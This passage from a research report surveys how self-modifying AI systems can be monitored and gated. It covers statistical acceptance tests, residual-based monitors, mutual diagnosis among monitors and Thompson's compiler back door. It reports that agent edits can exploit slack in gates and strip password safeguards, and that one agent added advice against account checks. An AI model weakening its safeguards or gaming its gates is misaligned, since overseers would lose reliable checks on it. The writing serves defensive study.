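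The software had detected a discrepancy but identified the wrong part as faulty. A faulty star tracker and a faulty estimate both produce a gap between the tracker's reading and the estimate, so this residual alone can't show which is wrong. A separate sun sensor could have. The designers had left it out of the check because it covered a narrower range of angles than the satellite used in normal observations, and false alarms would have interrupted the science. The software instead checked the sun's position using its own estimate of the satellite's direction, so the check could never reveal an error in that estimate.

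The software also didn't use the evidence in the gap's history. Random noise in a star tracker comes and goes, but this disagreement lasted for hours. A rule that accumulates evidence, such as CUSUM, could have distinguished the two. JAXA now recommends that satellites not reject their star trackers for long periods, and that they check for a wrong attitude using independent measurements, such as sun sensor readings or solar panel power.

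People could have intervened as well. Ground stations made contact three times between 5:49 and 10:04. The data showed abnormal temperatures and, on two passes, low power. The design relied on operators to notice that the software was rejecting star readings, but nobody had properly explained the procedure to them, and they took no special action.

Sometime between 10:06 and 10:10, the reaction wheels reached their limit. This triggered an alarm that did not depend on the wrong estimate, and the software switched to a fallback mode that uses thrusters to stop the rotation and turn the solar panels towards the sun. But the thrusters fired in the wrong directions and made the satellite spin faster, until the panels and an extended boom broke off at about 10:37.

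Operators had changed the fallback four weeks earlier, on 28 February, when they uploaded new thruster settings because the boom's extension had altered the satellite's balance. An employee of the company supporting the operation did not know that some negative numbers had to be converted to positive ones by hand. The company then skipped the planned simulator check because of a misunderstanding between two staff members. JAXA's later simulation with the same settings reproduced the runaway spin, so the check would probably have exposed the mistake.

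The wrong settings, like the rusted valve, affected no reading until the satellite had to use them. A proof or test of a fallback covers only the version people examined. If an AI system or its operators can change the fallback afterwards, somebody has to run the new version before relying on it.

### When behaviour is supposed to change

Hitomi's engineers at least knew how a healthy satellite should behave. Every method so far depends on a fixed description of healthy behavior. If the tank's owners fit a wider outlet that drains an eighth of the water each minute, the level settles at 40 cm instead of 50. Residuals A and B then stay away from zero permanently, even though the tank is working as its owners intend, because the model still describes the tank with its old outlet.

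Every change a self-modifying system makes creates this problem, because the change is meant to make the system behave differently. *RADE* (2026) defines a simple residual for comparing two versions of an AI system, the share of requests for which they choose different outcomes, such as answering or refusing. It notes that a difference isn't necessarily a failure. Suppose one new version of an agent repairs 17 tasks out of 100 and breaks 7, while another repairs 7 and breaks 17. Both differ from the old version on 24 tasks, so the residual is the same for the improvement as for the decline, just as the tank's residuals were the same for a leak and a weak pump.

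As with the pump, the remedy is another measurement. The tank's owners could require the level to stay above 35 cm, whatever outlet they fit. The wider outlet meets this requirement, and the original leak doesn't. But an alarm based on the requirement would sound 14 minutes after the crack opens, when the level falls below 35 cm, whereas a CUSUM on the residual would detect the leak in about 5 minutes. A model of normal behaviour can reveal a fault before it does harm, while a requirement reveals it only when the harm has begun, unless the designers add a safety margin, as they do when they compute a recoverable region.

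Cao, Deng and Kersting (2026), in *Blind to What They Can Fix*, measured the difference between the two kinds of alarm. They had AI agents write programs for five kinds of task, including two arcade games and managing a simulated online service. They then froze the programs and changed the environment in ways that left the tasks possible. They counted a program as failing if it kept less than half of its original score. In self-modification, the program changes rather than its surroundings, but the monitor still has to detect whether a difference is harmful.

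One monitor learned the normal ranges of many recorded quantities from 20 ordinary runs and raised the alarm when a run left those ranges. In the two games and the online service, it missed 0% to 18% of the failures and raised the alarm in 52% to 69% of the changed cases in which the program still worked. A second monitor tracked only the program's successes and raised the alarm when they fell below half their usual number. It missed 7% to 9% of the failures and raised the alarm in at most 11% of the working cases.

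The second monitor's rule is close to the study's own definition of failure, so part of the monitor's accuracy was built in. The approach is useful because the researchers had defined success before the change and could measure it while the program ran. In another task, compiling a daily report from several apps, the program couldn't check whether its report was correct. No such rule was possible, and the normal-range monitor missed 61% of the failures.

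A monitor also has to measure the right quantities. Cao and colleagues had told the agents to write checks for their own programs, and in four of the five domains these checks missed at least half of the failures. When the researchers added 32 more relations between recorded quantities to the checks, most of the misses disappeared, even when the relations were chosen at random. In control engineering terms, the failures were detectable from the records, but the agents had built residuals that didn't respond to them.

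Codex, one of the authoring models, missed far fewer failures when Cao and colleagues told it that it would be called back to fix its program only if its own checks raised an alarm. In one game, the share of failures missed by its new programs fell from 69% to 6%. Three open models given the same information about the report task still missed 84% to 100%. Codex could already repair most of the failures. When the researchers called it back in the same game without telling it what had changed, it fixed 69 of 77 failures that had raised no alarm.

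Setting thresholds takes extra care with language-model agents because the same agent can succeed at a task on one run and fail on the next. *Recoverability and Verifier Strength* (2026) measures this variation with a *null change*, which means running the agent again with nothing changed and recording how much the results differ. Only differences beyond that level count as effects of a real change, so the null change provides a baseline for the agent, as the record of normal running does for the tank.

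Designers could also relearn the model of normal behaviour after each approved change. *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models* (Xie, 2026) recommends monitoring deployed language models with methods such as CUSUM and notes that a fixed baseline may be inadequate for agents that learn. Relearning keeps the model up to date, but it can hide a slow decline. If each of 50 changes lowers performance by 1% and the monitor relearns its baseline each time, it may never raise the alarm, although performance ends up almost 40% lower. Designers therefore need to keep the system's original requirements even when they update the model of its usual behaviour.

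Tayebati and colleagues keep part of that standard fixed. Their gate rejects a new rule if any score on a replayed case falls by 0.05 or more on a 0-to-1 scale, but it replays at most two previously successful cases per rule.

The hardest case is a system that also changes its evaluator, the program that scores it, as in the Red Queen Gödel Machine. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) proposes freezing a set of candidate versions and scoring all of them with the old evaluator, the new evaluator and a protected reference that the system can't change. If the two evaluators disagree about a candidate, the reference shows which one better matches real outcomes.

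## How much testing it takes to catch a harmful change

A protected reference keeps the standard of harm fixed, but testers still have to run enough tests to detect a harmful change. If a change makes an agent fail on one task in 10,000, a trial of 100 tasks has a 99% chance of showing no failures. The number of tests needed depends on how rare or small the harm is and on how many changes the gate has to check.

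### Rare harms

If a version fails on a share p of tasks, the chance that it passes n independent tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out that failure rate with 95% confidence, testers need this chance to be below 5%, which takes about 3/p tests. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 tests without a failure. If one test fails, they need about 47,000 in total, with no second failure, to rule out the same rate.

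A long run of tests without a failure supports only modest predictions about later tasks. Suppose the testers initially treat every failure rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After n tests without a failure, the chance that the next m tasks all succeed is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). So after 30,000 such tests, there is about a 50% chance that the next 30,000 tasks all succeed, and about a 3% chance that the next million do.

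Littlewood and Strigini (1993) described the classic limit on this kind of evidence in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) recall that the earlier paper was prompted by a requirement that some safety-critical systems have a failure probability below 10⁻⁹ per hour. To demonstrate this by the 3/p rule, one copy of the software would have to run without failure for 3 billion hours, or about 340,000 years. They also considered other evidence, such as how quickly failures become rarer as engineers fix bugs, models of the software's structure, and good engineering practice. They concluded that even together, these could not demonstrate such reliability for complex software.

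Self-modification makes this harder, because tests of the old version are only indirect evidence about the new one. An agent that changes itself every day would need to pass 30,000 tests a day without a failure to keep ruling out a 1-in-10,000 failure, unless someone could prove that a change does not affect the relevant behaviour.

Testers who know what triggers a harm need far fewer tests. In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) gave agents tasks with a planted trap, a note containing another user's password. If such a trap turned up in 1 real task in 1,000 and the agent fell for it 1 time in 10, the overall failure rate would be 1 in 10,000, but 29 trap tasks without a failure would be enough to rule out the 1-in-10 rate. This works only for harms that somebody has thought of. All such evidence is also weaker if the task looks like a test to the model, because the model may then behave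 differently than it would in real use.

### The Statistical Gödel Machine

Many changes help on some tasks and hurt on others, so a gate has to estimate the net effect. *SGM* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Statistical Gödel Machine, which replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a statistical test. Its gate repeatedly runs the current and proposed versions under the same conditions and records the difference in score each time. It accepts the proposal only if a lower confidence bound on the average difference is above zero.

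One way to calculate the bound uses an inequality that Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963:

lower bound = observed average gain − (b − a) × √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

Every difference must lie between a and b, which are −1 and 1 if scores run from 0 to 1. The number of paired tests is n, and δ is the chance of error the designers allow. For an observed gain of 0.02, the lower bound is above zero when n is greater than 2 ln(1/δ)/0.02², which is about 15,000 tests when δ is 5%.

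That 5% applies to a single change. Because these risks add up, Wu and colleagues use an *error budget*, a limit on the chance of accepting even one harmful change during the whole run. Spreading 5% evenly over 100 changes leaves a 0.05% risk for each, which raises the number of tests needed per change to about 38,000.

| Observed gain | Tests for one change | Tests per change, 100 changes | Tests per change, 10,000 changes |
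|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 150 | 380 | 610 |
| 0.1 | 600 | 1,500 | 2,400 |
| 0.02 | 15,000 | 38,000 | 61,000 |
| 0.01 | 60,000 | 152,000 | 244,000 |

The size of the gain affects the number of tests needed much more than the number of changes does. At a gain of 0.02, going from 100 changes to 10,000 adds 23,000 tests per change, while halving the gain to 0.01 adds 114,000. The table assumes that the observed gain equals the true gain. A change with a true gain of 0.02 will show a smaller gain about half the time, so a gate that ran 15,000 tests would reject about half of such changes.

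The budget doesn't have to be split evenly across changes. Wu and colleagues start from a schedule in which the allowance for change number t is proportional to 1/t. Over 100 changes, detecting a gain of 0.02 then takes about 23,000 tests for the first change and 46,000 for the last. Their refinement uses the budget only on proposals that do well in a quick first screening. When they artificially added 4 points to the accuracy of proposals in the full test, the refined schedule accepted one proposal and the original accepted none. But different rounds reached the full test in the two runs, so chance may explain part of the difference.

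Their default test uses *e-values*, which work like a bet. A tester starts with £1 and, at each paired test, stakes a fraction λ of the money on the new version. The money is then multiplied by 1 + λX, where X is the new version's score minus the old version's. The tester accepts the change if the money reaches £20. When the new version is no better on average, the money doesn't grow on average, and the chance that it ever reaches £20 is at most 1 in 20. Like CUSUM, this method accumulates evidence from one test to the next, and the tester can stop at any point without raising the error rate.

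E-values can also need far fewer tests than Hoeffding's bound, which allows for the most variable results possible. Suppose a new version fixes 3% of tasks, breaks 1% and ties on the rest, for a gain of 0.02. Ties leave the money unchanged. A tester who stakes half the money each time needs about 600 tests on average. If the new version wins 51% of the tests and loses 49%, the gain is the same, but a tester using the best stake still needs about 15,000 tests. The stake has to suit the task, and Wu and colleagues stake everything each time, so a single test that went from complete success to complete failure would reduce the money to zero for good.

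In the main experiment, the proposals were new training settings for a program that sorts small pictures into 100 categories. Over ten rounds, the gate accepted one proposal, which raised accuracy from 56.05% to 61.56% across 30 pairs of training runs. On a set of larger pictures, one proposal looked 2.9 points better after a few short runs but was 4 points worse after 12 longer ones, and the gate rejected it.

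Thirty pairs are few for a gain of 5.5 points. If accuracy differences could range from −100 to 100 points, Hoeffding's bound would require about 1,500 pairs at this experiment's 10% error level. With 30 pairs, the bound meets that error level only if all the differences lie within a range of about 28 points. That assumption is plausible for repeated training runs, but the test does not establish it. The guarantee also assumes that the results are independent and that the evaluation stays the same over time. Wu and colleagues did not test the gate on agents built on language models.

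### Strict gates can stop improvement

Wu and colleagues limit the chance of accepting even one harmful change because they treat every accepted change as permanent. A system that can undo changes may be able to tolerate more risk. *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) proposes a gate called TRUST, which limits the share of accepted changes that cause an unacceptable loss. This rule allows a few bad changes in a run that accepts many good ones.

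*PACE* (2026) describes an even looser gate. It tests each change separately at a fixed error rate, because a correction across rounds was so cautious that it sometimes missed real improvements. This gives a weaker guarantee for the run as a whole. At an error rate of 5% per change, a run of 30 useless proposals could have a 79% chance of at least one being accepted.

Gao and colleagues compared these gates on agents that rewrote their own harnesses for 30 rounds. They tested two language models on two question-answering benchmarks and one programming benchmark, with five runs of each combination of model and benchmark. They used a pool of 200 tasks to decide whether to accept changes and a separate 300 tasks to measure the results. The table shows averages across the six combinations. The greedy gate accepts any change that raises the score.

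| Gate | Accepted changes that brought no improvement | Improving changes accepted | Final gain, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 46% | 51% | 23.6 |
| Fixed error rate per change | 1% | 8% | 22.4 |
| TRUST | 3% | 14% | 24.8 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, Hoeffding test | 0% | 0.6% | 2.8 |
| Statistical Gödel Machine, test adjusted for variance | 0% | 0% | 0 |

The two versions of the Statistical Gödel Machine accepted a total of three changes across all runs. They accepted so few because, with a 5% error budget spread over 30 rounds, Hoeffding's bound on 200 tests can certify a gain only if the observed gain is at least about 0.25.

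The greedy gate's agents finished with scores almost as high as TRUST's, although nearly half of the changes it accepted brought no improvement. Selection can evidently improve an agent even when individual changes are poor, as in the Darwin Gödel Machine. But at some point in a run, the greedy agents' scores fell by an average of 5 points from an earlier peak, compared with 0.05 points under TRUST. Anyone using the agent during such a fall would have had a worse agent than an earlier version.

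TRUST's formal guarantee is much weaker than these results. With the experiment's settings, it limits the share of accepted changes that lower the true score by 10 points or more to 30% on average. The guarantee also depends on a correction for reusing the same tests. An agent that learns from its results can produce changes that help only on those 200 tasks, so TRUST requires stronger evidence from tasks it has used before. In one of the six combinations, 23% of accepted changes brought no improvement without the correction, and that share fell to zero with a strong version of it. Gao and colleagues don't have a way to work out from data how strong the correction should be.

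Using fresh tests for every change avoids this problem, but at 38,000 tests each, 100 changes need 3.8 million. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2025) prove in *Utility-Learning Tension in Self-Modifying Agents* that one set of tests can serve for any number of changes if the designers cap the complexity of the family of models the system may reach, and fix both that family and the acceptance thresholds before they see the tests. The margin of error is roughly proportional to √(K/n), where K is the cap and n is the number of tests, so a system with a lot of freedom to change still needs a very large number of tests.

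The agent may also find weaknesses in the gate. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (2026) applies Wu and colleagues' budget to a language model that edits its own harness. It warns that the model's proposals may exploit slack in the statistics and that an edit can change the conditions under which the gate judges it. The individual tests have proofs, but the paper offers no proof for the combination.

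### Weighing gains against losses

The rule that Cai and colleagues derive for agent harnesses measures gains and losses separately. L is the contribution of previously failed tasks to the change in the overall average, so an agent that fails 30% of its tasks and fixes 40% of those has an L of 0.12. D is the average size of the change, up or down, on tasks that used to succeed. The rule has two gates, L ≥ τ and D ≤ d, and the designers must choose the thresholds τ and d so that:

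τ − e_L − (1 − Z + e_Z)(d + e_D) > 0

Z is the measured failure rate, and each e is the margin of error for the quantity in its subscript. The first two terms together give the smallest gain, and the product gives the largest loss, that is consistent with the evidence.

Take the agent with L = 0.12 and Z = 0.3, and set τ to 0.12 and d to 0.05. If every margin of error is 0.02, the left side is 0.12 − 0.02 − 0.72 × 0.07, or about 0.05, and a change that passes both gates is safe to adopt. If every margin is 0.05, the left side is 0.12 − 0.05 − 0.75 × 0.10, slightly below zero. The agent may have improved just as much, but the rule rejects the change because the tests were too imprecise.

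The rule also has a ceiling. A change can't add more than the agent currently lacks, while the rule always subtracts the full loss that d allows. It can therefore approve a change only while:

average reward < 1 − (1 − Z)d − e

Here e combines the margins of error. On pass-or-fail tasks, with d and e both at 0.05, if an agent's success rate is above about 90%, the rule would reject even a change that fixed every remaining failure and broke nothing. Perfect measurement would raise this ceiling only to about 95%.

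Cai and colleagues get past this ceiling with a second rule, which subtracts the loss measured for the particular change instead of the largest loss allowed. A change that breaks nothing can then be accepted with a smaller gain. But when the agent's average reward is close to the maximum, the remaining gains are small, and verifying small gains takes many test runs. If u is the gap between the average reward and the maximum, any reliable rule needs a number of runs at least proportional to 1/u in the worst case. For one example, Cai and colleagues prove that a particular test design is sufficient. Its number of tasks and its number of runs per task are each roughly proportional to 1/u², so the total number of runs is roughly proportional to 1/u⁴. With other conditions equal, shrinking the gap from 0.1 to 0.01 multiplies the minimum number of runs by 10 and the number used by that design by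 about 10,000.

They also tried a rule of this kind on data-science programming tasks. It used 48 validation tasks for each of four groups of proposals and approved 2 of 288 proposed changes. Repeated runs on other tasks suggested that 26% to 39% of the proposals met the target, depending on how the agent had generated them, although the uncertainty was wide. The rule rejected one change with an estimated L of 0.146, well above the required 0.05, because the lower confidence bound was 0.038. Later runs supported an overall gain of at least 0.056, so the rule had missed a good change because it had too few tests.

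### Rules that pass one at a time

The self-healing harness of Tayebati and colleagues uses much less evidence, at most five replayed sessions per round of testing. It wraps an ordinary agent in software that repeats four steps:

1. It scores the agent's work after each turn. It flags a session if the score has gone ten readings without a new high while still below 0.5, or has dropped more than 0.15 below its best.
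2. It records the problem in a workspace that the agent can read.
3. The agent examines the record and writes a rule for itself, such as "verify the target path before any destructive action."
4. The software replays up to three failed sessions and up to two protected ones, in which some scores had been good. It keeps the rule if the targeted score rises by at least 0.05 in a failed session and no score falls by 0.05 or more in any of them.

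When replay is impossible, the software checks whether the same failure happens less often over the next three sessions. This weaker test doesn't check for side effects.

Tayebati and colleagues ran agents with and without the harness on three benchmarks, covering everyday apps, command-line work and customer service. They used four language models and made 16 comparisons in total. The agents proposed 2,306 rules, and the gate kept 1,244. Of the 383 rules it rejected after replay, 211 damaged something else and the other 172 only failed to fix their target. On the command-line benchmark, which didn't allow replay, the gate kept all 70 proposed rules.

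Average task scores were higher with the harness in all 16 comparisons, but only two of the differences were statistically clear. In the largest comparison, the score rose from 0.701 to 0.723. The harness raised the total cost by 72%, and tasks took between 1.7 and 7 times as long.

The figure of 211 could be too low or too high as a count of harmful proposals. It could be too low because two protected sessions miss most side effects. If a rule breaks 5% of working tasks, two random sessions have a 10% chance of including one of those tasks, and a 95% chance takes 59 sessions. The count could be too high because an agent's score can fall by chance when it repeats a session. Tayebati and colleagues didn't measure how often a second replay would give the same verdict. If a round compared 20 scores and each had a 5% chance of a random drop of that size, the gate would reject 64% of harmless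 rules. Evaluator errors can also affect the count. During development, the scoring models wrongly blamed the harness's own tools in 14% of sampled explanations, until the researchers revised the models' instructions.

The accepted rules caused a different problem in one run on the apps benchmark. The number of active rules grew from 13 in the first quarter of the tasks to 70 in the last, and the harness's advantage over the plain agent fell from +0.017 to −0.016, although every rule had passed its own test. The agent may have had too much text to attend to, or some rules may have conflicted, but the data don't show which. A growing rule set doesn't always reduce the advantage. Of the four other runs with comparable records, the advantage trended upward in three, and its fall in the fourth was not statistically clear.

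If the 57 extra rules contributed equally to the harm, each caused a loss of about 0.0006. Certifying a loss that small with Hoeffding's bound would take roughly 18 million paired tests, so no practical test of a single rule would have found it. The total loss of 0.033 is easier to detect, but only by testing the whole set.

The harness retested the whole set but still missed the decline. It replayed only sessions that the software had saved after a failure, while the decline was spread over all the tasks. It looked for drops of at least 0.05 in a single session, which is larger than the average decline. And if the agent got worse because it had trouble finding the right rule among 70, replaying an old session might not have recreated that difficulty. Periodically comparing the agent with the original on a large enough random sample of current tasks would avoid the first two problems.

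Tayebati and colleagues list further limits. They didn't run a version that accepted the same rules without testing them, so it's unclear how much the gate contributed to the higher scores. Each comparison used one random seed, although early rules affect which rules the agent proposes later. They assumed the agent would not try to get around the gate, and their scores measured task performance rather than safety.

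### Losing safeguards one by one

An accepted change can also remove a safeguard without any test of current behaviour revealing the loss. So and colleagues gave an agent four overlapping safeguards against using another person's password. Each note named its owner, and the agent had instructions to compare a noted password with the user's own, to check the account after logging in, and to use only the user's passwords. For the main model, either the owner's name or the instruction to compare passwords was enough by itself, so deleting one of them caused almost no harm that a test could detect. The researchers calculate that if a deletion causes new harm in 0.8% of trap tasks, a gate needs about 200 paired tests for an 80% chance of detecting that harm at least once.

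They then ran loops with a proposal to delete one safeguard in every round. A gate decided whether to accept each deletion by comparing the agent with and without that safeguard on 40 tasks. The agent ended up unprotected in five of six runs when the gate accepted any rise in task success, and in none when the gate required a statistically significant rise.

The significance test failed when a safeguard made the agent less successful at its tasks. In a simulated operations service, So and colleagues made one safeguard reduce task success by 15 points. The gate kept all six agents protected when each comparison used 20 tasks, but all six lost their protection when it used 40. The larger sample made it easier to detect the real gain in task success from deleting the safeguard, so the gate approved the deletion.

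Testing directly for harm helped, but it didn't preserve the spare safeguards. In the password tasks, a gate that ran 120 trap tasks on each version left none of its six agents unprotected, but one more deletion could have left five of them unprotected. When So and colleagues ran the final versions with a weaker language model, those agents misused passwords in 21% of runs. The weaker model relied mainly on the labels naming each note's owner, which some versions had lost. Losing safeguards made much less difference with two stronger models.

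A better gate tested each new version with each remaining safeguard removed in turn, using 30 trap tasks per safeguard. It reduced misuse under the weaker model to 4%. In most of these experiments, researchers planted the deletions, so the results show how gates respond to them, not how often agents propose them. So and colleagues also tried restoring the original safety text after every edit, which kept all four safeguards in place. One of those agents still added a tip elsewhere in its instructions that advised against extra account checks.

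## Whether a damaged system can recognise its own damage

A system that noticed its own decline could avoid much of the expense of outside testing. It may also have information that outside testers lack, such as a record of its reasoning. But a harmful change can affect the part of the system that judges whether it has declined. Psychologists and neurologists have studied this problem in humans by comparing people's reports about themselves with their test results.

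### People who misjudge their own impairment

Van Dongen and Dinges (2005), in *Sleep, Circadian Rhythms, and Psychomotor Vigilance*, describe a two-week experiment on insufficient sleep. Healthy adults lived in a laboratory and spent four, six or eight hours in bed each night. Every two hours during the day they took a set of tests, including a ten-minute reaction-time test. Any reaction of half a second or more counted as a lapse of attention.

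Lapses stayed rare in the eight-hour group and kept increasing in the other two. After 14 nights, the six-hour group performed about as badly as people who had missed one night of sleep, and the four-hour group about as badly as people who had missed two. Both groups' sleepiness ratings rose at first and then barely changed. The ratings didn't clearly differ between the two groups, although their test results did. Perhaps people judge their sleepiness against the last few days. If so, they would fail to detect a slow decline, just as a monitor does when it keeps updating its baseline.

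On an arithmetic test, the four-hour group did about as well at the end of the two weeks as at the start, so even a member who compared the two scores would have seen no harm. The eight-hour group, however, had improved steadily with practice. Van Dongen and Dinges point out that without this control group, researchers could have concluded that short sleep did no damage. A self-modifying system that also learns from experience has the same problem, because its learning can offset the harm from a bad change. To see the harm, designers need to compare it with a copy that keeps learning without the change.

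*The Effect of Sleep Loss on Retrospective Metacognitive Judgements* (Sundelin, Jemstedt and colleagues, 2025) tested how well sleep-deprived people judge their own performance, which is different from how sleepy they feel. The researchers kept 91 people awake for a night, let another 91 sleep, and had everyone rate their own results on five short tests the next day. They then checked whether people who scored below the median had also rated themselves below the median. The ratings were right 55% of the time in the sleepless group and 59% in the rested group.

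Sundelin and colleagues estimate a less than 1% chance that sleep loss lowers this figure by more than ten percentage points. But the rested group had little accuracy to lose, because it scored only nine points above the roughly 50% expected from guessing. Participants may also have allowed for their tiredness when they rated themselves. The earlier studies that Sundelin and colleagues review had mixed results on whether sleep loss makes people overconfident. In one, people became less aware of their errors after three nights of short sleep, but not after one night without sleep.

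How well people judge their own impairment also depends on what they are asked. In *Effects of circadian misalignment on cognition in chronic shift workers*, workers' ratings of their own performance had no significant relationship with any test result. But the workers whose reported sleepiness rose most when their schedule conflicted with their body clock also had the largest increase in lapses. A report of a specific symptom may therefore be more informative than a general opinion of how well one is doing, although the two-week experiment shows that sleepiness can also stop tracking performance.

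Brain damage can leave people unaware of their own deficits, even obvious ones such as paralysis. This condition is called *anosognosia*. *Anosognosia for motor deficits in patients with left hemisphere lesions* (Simioni, Basilico and Gandola, 2025) traces the term to Joseph Babinski, who introduced it in 1914 for two stroke patients who seemed not to know that their left side was paralysed. In severe cases, patients deny the paralysis even while a doctor demonstrates it, and may insist that they have clapped when asked to.

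Studies of patients with damage to the right side of the brain have found anosognosia, or unawareness of one's own impairment, in 13% to 58% of them, depending partly on the definition and on how soon after the injury doctors ask. Damage to the left side often impairs language, which makes anosognosia harder to assess. Simioni and colleagues cite a study of 42 such patients in which a spoken interview excluded 22 and found anosognosia in 10% of the rest. A test that used drawings instead of speech excluded only 12 and found it in 40% of the rest. Anyone who assessed AI systems only by their written answers could make a similar mistake, because some faults would also stop a system from giving a usable answer.

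Doctors can produce this condition temporarily. Before some epilepsy operations, they inject a barbiturate that shuts down one half of the brain for a few minutes and weakens the opposite side of the body. In one study, all eight patients could later recall the weakness after an injection on the left, but none could after an injection on the right. Later studies found a smaller difference between the sides but confirmed that one drug can cause both a deficit and unawareness of it.

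*The neurological implications of metacognition* describes one explanation, in which the brain normally compares a person's intended movement with the actual one, and the damage stops it from computing the difference, which control engineers call the residual. Emotional factors may add to the effect. Another hypothesis is that the brain gives old beliefs about the body too much weight compared with new evidence from the senses. *Updating beliefs beyond the here-and-now* tested this hypothesis on 26 stroke patients.

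A damaged system may keep some information about its damage. According to *Systematic Review of the Treatment of Anosognosia for Hemiplegia in Stroke*, stroke patients often deny their paralysis in words while acting as if they know about it. Simioni and colleagues also describe a patient who recognised the paralysis for two days after doctors stimulated the balance organs of the inner ear. An AI system that reports no fault may therefore still contain evidence of one, and an observer can look for it in the system's behaviour or internal records.

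### Parts that test one another

A system made of several parts can have them test one another, but a faulty part may give wrong results. Preparata, Metze and Chien (1966), in *On the Connection Assignment Problem of Diagnosable Systems*, worked out when such a system can still find its faults. They assumed that a sound part is always right about the parts it tests, while a faulty part can return any verdict, including a correct one.

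The smallest case has two units, A and B, which test each other:

| Actual state | A's verdict on B | B's verdict on A |
|---|---|---|
| Both sound | Sound | Sound |
| Only A faulty | Either | Faulty |
| Only B faulty | Faulty | Either |
| Both faulty | Either | Either |

If each unit reports that the other is faulty, the last three rows all fit. Someone who knows that exactly one unit is faulty can rule out the last row but still can't tell which of the other two is correct. Repeating the tests doesn't help, because the faulty unit can return the same result every time. The Hitomi satellite's software had this problem when it wrongly identified the star tracker as faulty.

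The same symmetry arises in larger systems. Suppose a system has 2t units, up to t of which may be faulty. Divide them into two equal groups, and suppose every unit's tests pass the units in its own group and fail those in the other. These results could occur whichever group is faulty, so nobody can tell from them which one it is, however many tests the units run. Finding up to t faulty units therefore takes at least 2t + 1 units.

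Preparata and colleagues also proved that 2t + 1 units are enough if every unit tests every other:

1. Look for a loop of units in which each one reports that the next is sound. If any unit in the loop is sound, its verdict is right, so the next unit is sound too, and so on around the loop. The units in a loop are therefore either all sound or all faulty.
2. If a loop contains at least t + 1 units, they can't all be faulty, because at most t units are. They must all be sound.
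3. Such a loop always exists, because at least t + 1 of the units are sound and they all give one another good verdicts.
4. Any unit in that loop is a reliable tester, and its verdicts on the remaining units identify the faulty ones.

If at most one of three units A, B and C is faulty, and A and B approve each other but both reject C, then C is faulty. If two units may be faulty, this doesn't follow, because A and B could be the faulty ones.

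The units don't all have to test one another, but to find up to t faults at once, each unit needs at least t others to test it. Finding up to ten faults at once therefore takes 21 units and at least 210 tests. Engineers who only need to find one faulty unit, so that they can replace it and test again, can use an arrangement from Preparata and colleagues that needs only 39 tests per round for the same 21 units. Both methods need at least 2t + 1 units.

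A system can't confirm that it is free of faults by having each unit approve the next. If every unit in a single loop approves the next, there may be no faults, or every unit may be faulty. People can rule out the second case only if they have some other reason to believe that the number of faults is limited.

For a self-modifying system, the weakest assumption is that only a limited number of monitors will be faulty at once. Suppose each of three monitors has an independent 5% chance of being faulty after a change. The chance that two or more are faulty is about 0.7%. If one change in 100 also damages something all the monitors depend on, such as a shared log or language model, that chance rises to about 1.7%, and adding more monitors can't bring it below 1%. If an agent asks five copies of itself to judge a change to their common weights, the change has already affected all five, so the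 number of independent judgments is closer to one than to five.

A system can diagnose itself under less demanding conditions when its faulty parts stop producing output. Duarte, Rodrigues and colleagues (2022), in *A Distributed System-level Diagnosis Model for the Implementation of Unreliable Failure Detectors*, note that the 1966 model allows what computer scientists now call Byzantine faults, in which a faulty part can produce any output. Their own model covers only crashes, after which a program produces no output at all. A program that answers a test correctly must then be running, and a faulty tester can't give a false result because it reports nothing. One program can do all the testing if the others have crashed. False alarms are still a problem because a slow program looks the same as a crashed one until it answers.

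Designers can also avoid the 2t + 1 requirement by making sure that one particular tester is sound, because the argument from symmetry works only if any unit may be faulty. If a proof and a protected location guarantee that A works, A's test of B reliably shows whether B is faulty, and two units are enough. This is another reason to keep a monitor outside the system's reach. The guarantee must also cover the monitor's inputs, because a sound monitor will give a false result if the log it reads has been falsified.

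### A fault in the tool that does the checking

A system can inspect its own source code and find nothing wrong when the fault is in the *compiler*, the program that translates source code into machine code a computer can run. Ken Thompson, who co-created the Unix operating system, described such a fault in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. His example was the compiler for the programming language C, which was itself written in C, so engineers used the existing compiler to build each new version.

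Thompson's method had three stages:

1. He added an instruction to the compiler so that, when it translated the Unix login program, it inserted a back door, an extra way to log in.
2. He added another instruction so that, when the compiler translated its own source code, it inserted both of these instructions into the new compiler.
3. He built the altered compiler and then removed both instructions from the source code.

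The source code of the compiler and the login program was now clean, but the compiler's machine code still inserted the back door. When anyone used this compiler to build a new one from the clean source, the new one inserted the back door too, so even reading every line of the source code would not reveal it.

An AI system that repaired itself by restoring its source code could have the same problem. Even if every source file matched the checkpoint, rebuilding the system with a damaged tool would bring back the fault. A checkpoint therefore has to include the tools that turn the saved files into a running system. In an agent, these might include the program that combines its instructions and memories into the text the model reads.

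Wheeler (2009), in *Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling*, developed a check that uses a second, independent compiler. In the simplest case, where the suspect compiler should have been built from its own source code, the check works as follows:

1. Use the second compiler to translate the suspect compiler's source code. Call the result X. Its machine code will differ from the suspect's, because the two compilers translate in different ways, but it should behave as the source code specifies.
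2. Use X to translate the same source code again. Call the result Y.
3. Compare Y with the suspect compiler's machine code, bit by bit.

If the suspect is clean, it and Y were compiled from the same source code by programs that behave the same way, so they should be identical. A hidden back door in the suspect would make them differ. The method requires a compiler that always gives the same output for the same input. A match shows only that the machine code corresponds to the source, so people still have to read the source to know that it contains nothing harmful.

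The second compiler can be slow and can even have faults of its own, as long as they don't reproduce the same back door. If Y and the suspect match, that is strong evidence against such a back door. A difference is only a warning, because the comparison can't show which compiler caused it, just as two units rejecting each other doesn't show which one is faulty.

Checks that a program runs on itself are weaker than a comparison with an independent program when one misunderstanding affects both the program and its checks, but they have the advantage that they can inspect intermediate results. In an experiment that Nancy Leveson and colleagues published in 1990, 24 programmers added self-checks to existing programs for an aerospace task, writing some from the specification alone and others after reading the code. The checks caught few of the known faults. Some would have worked in a different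 part of the program, and many reported errors that did not exist. The programmers also differed greatly in how well they wrote checks.

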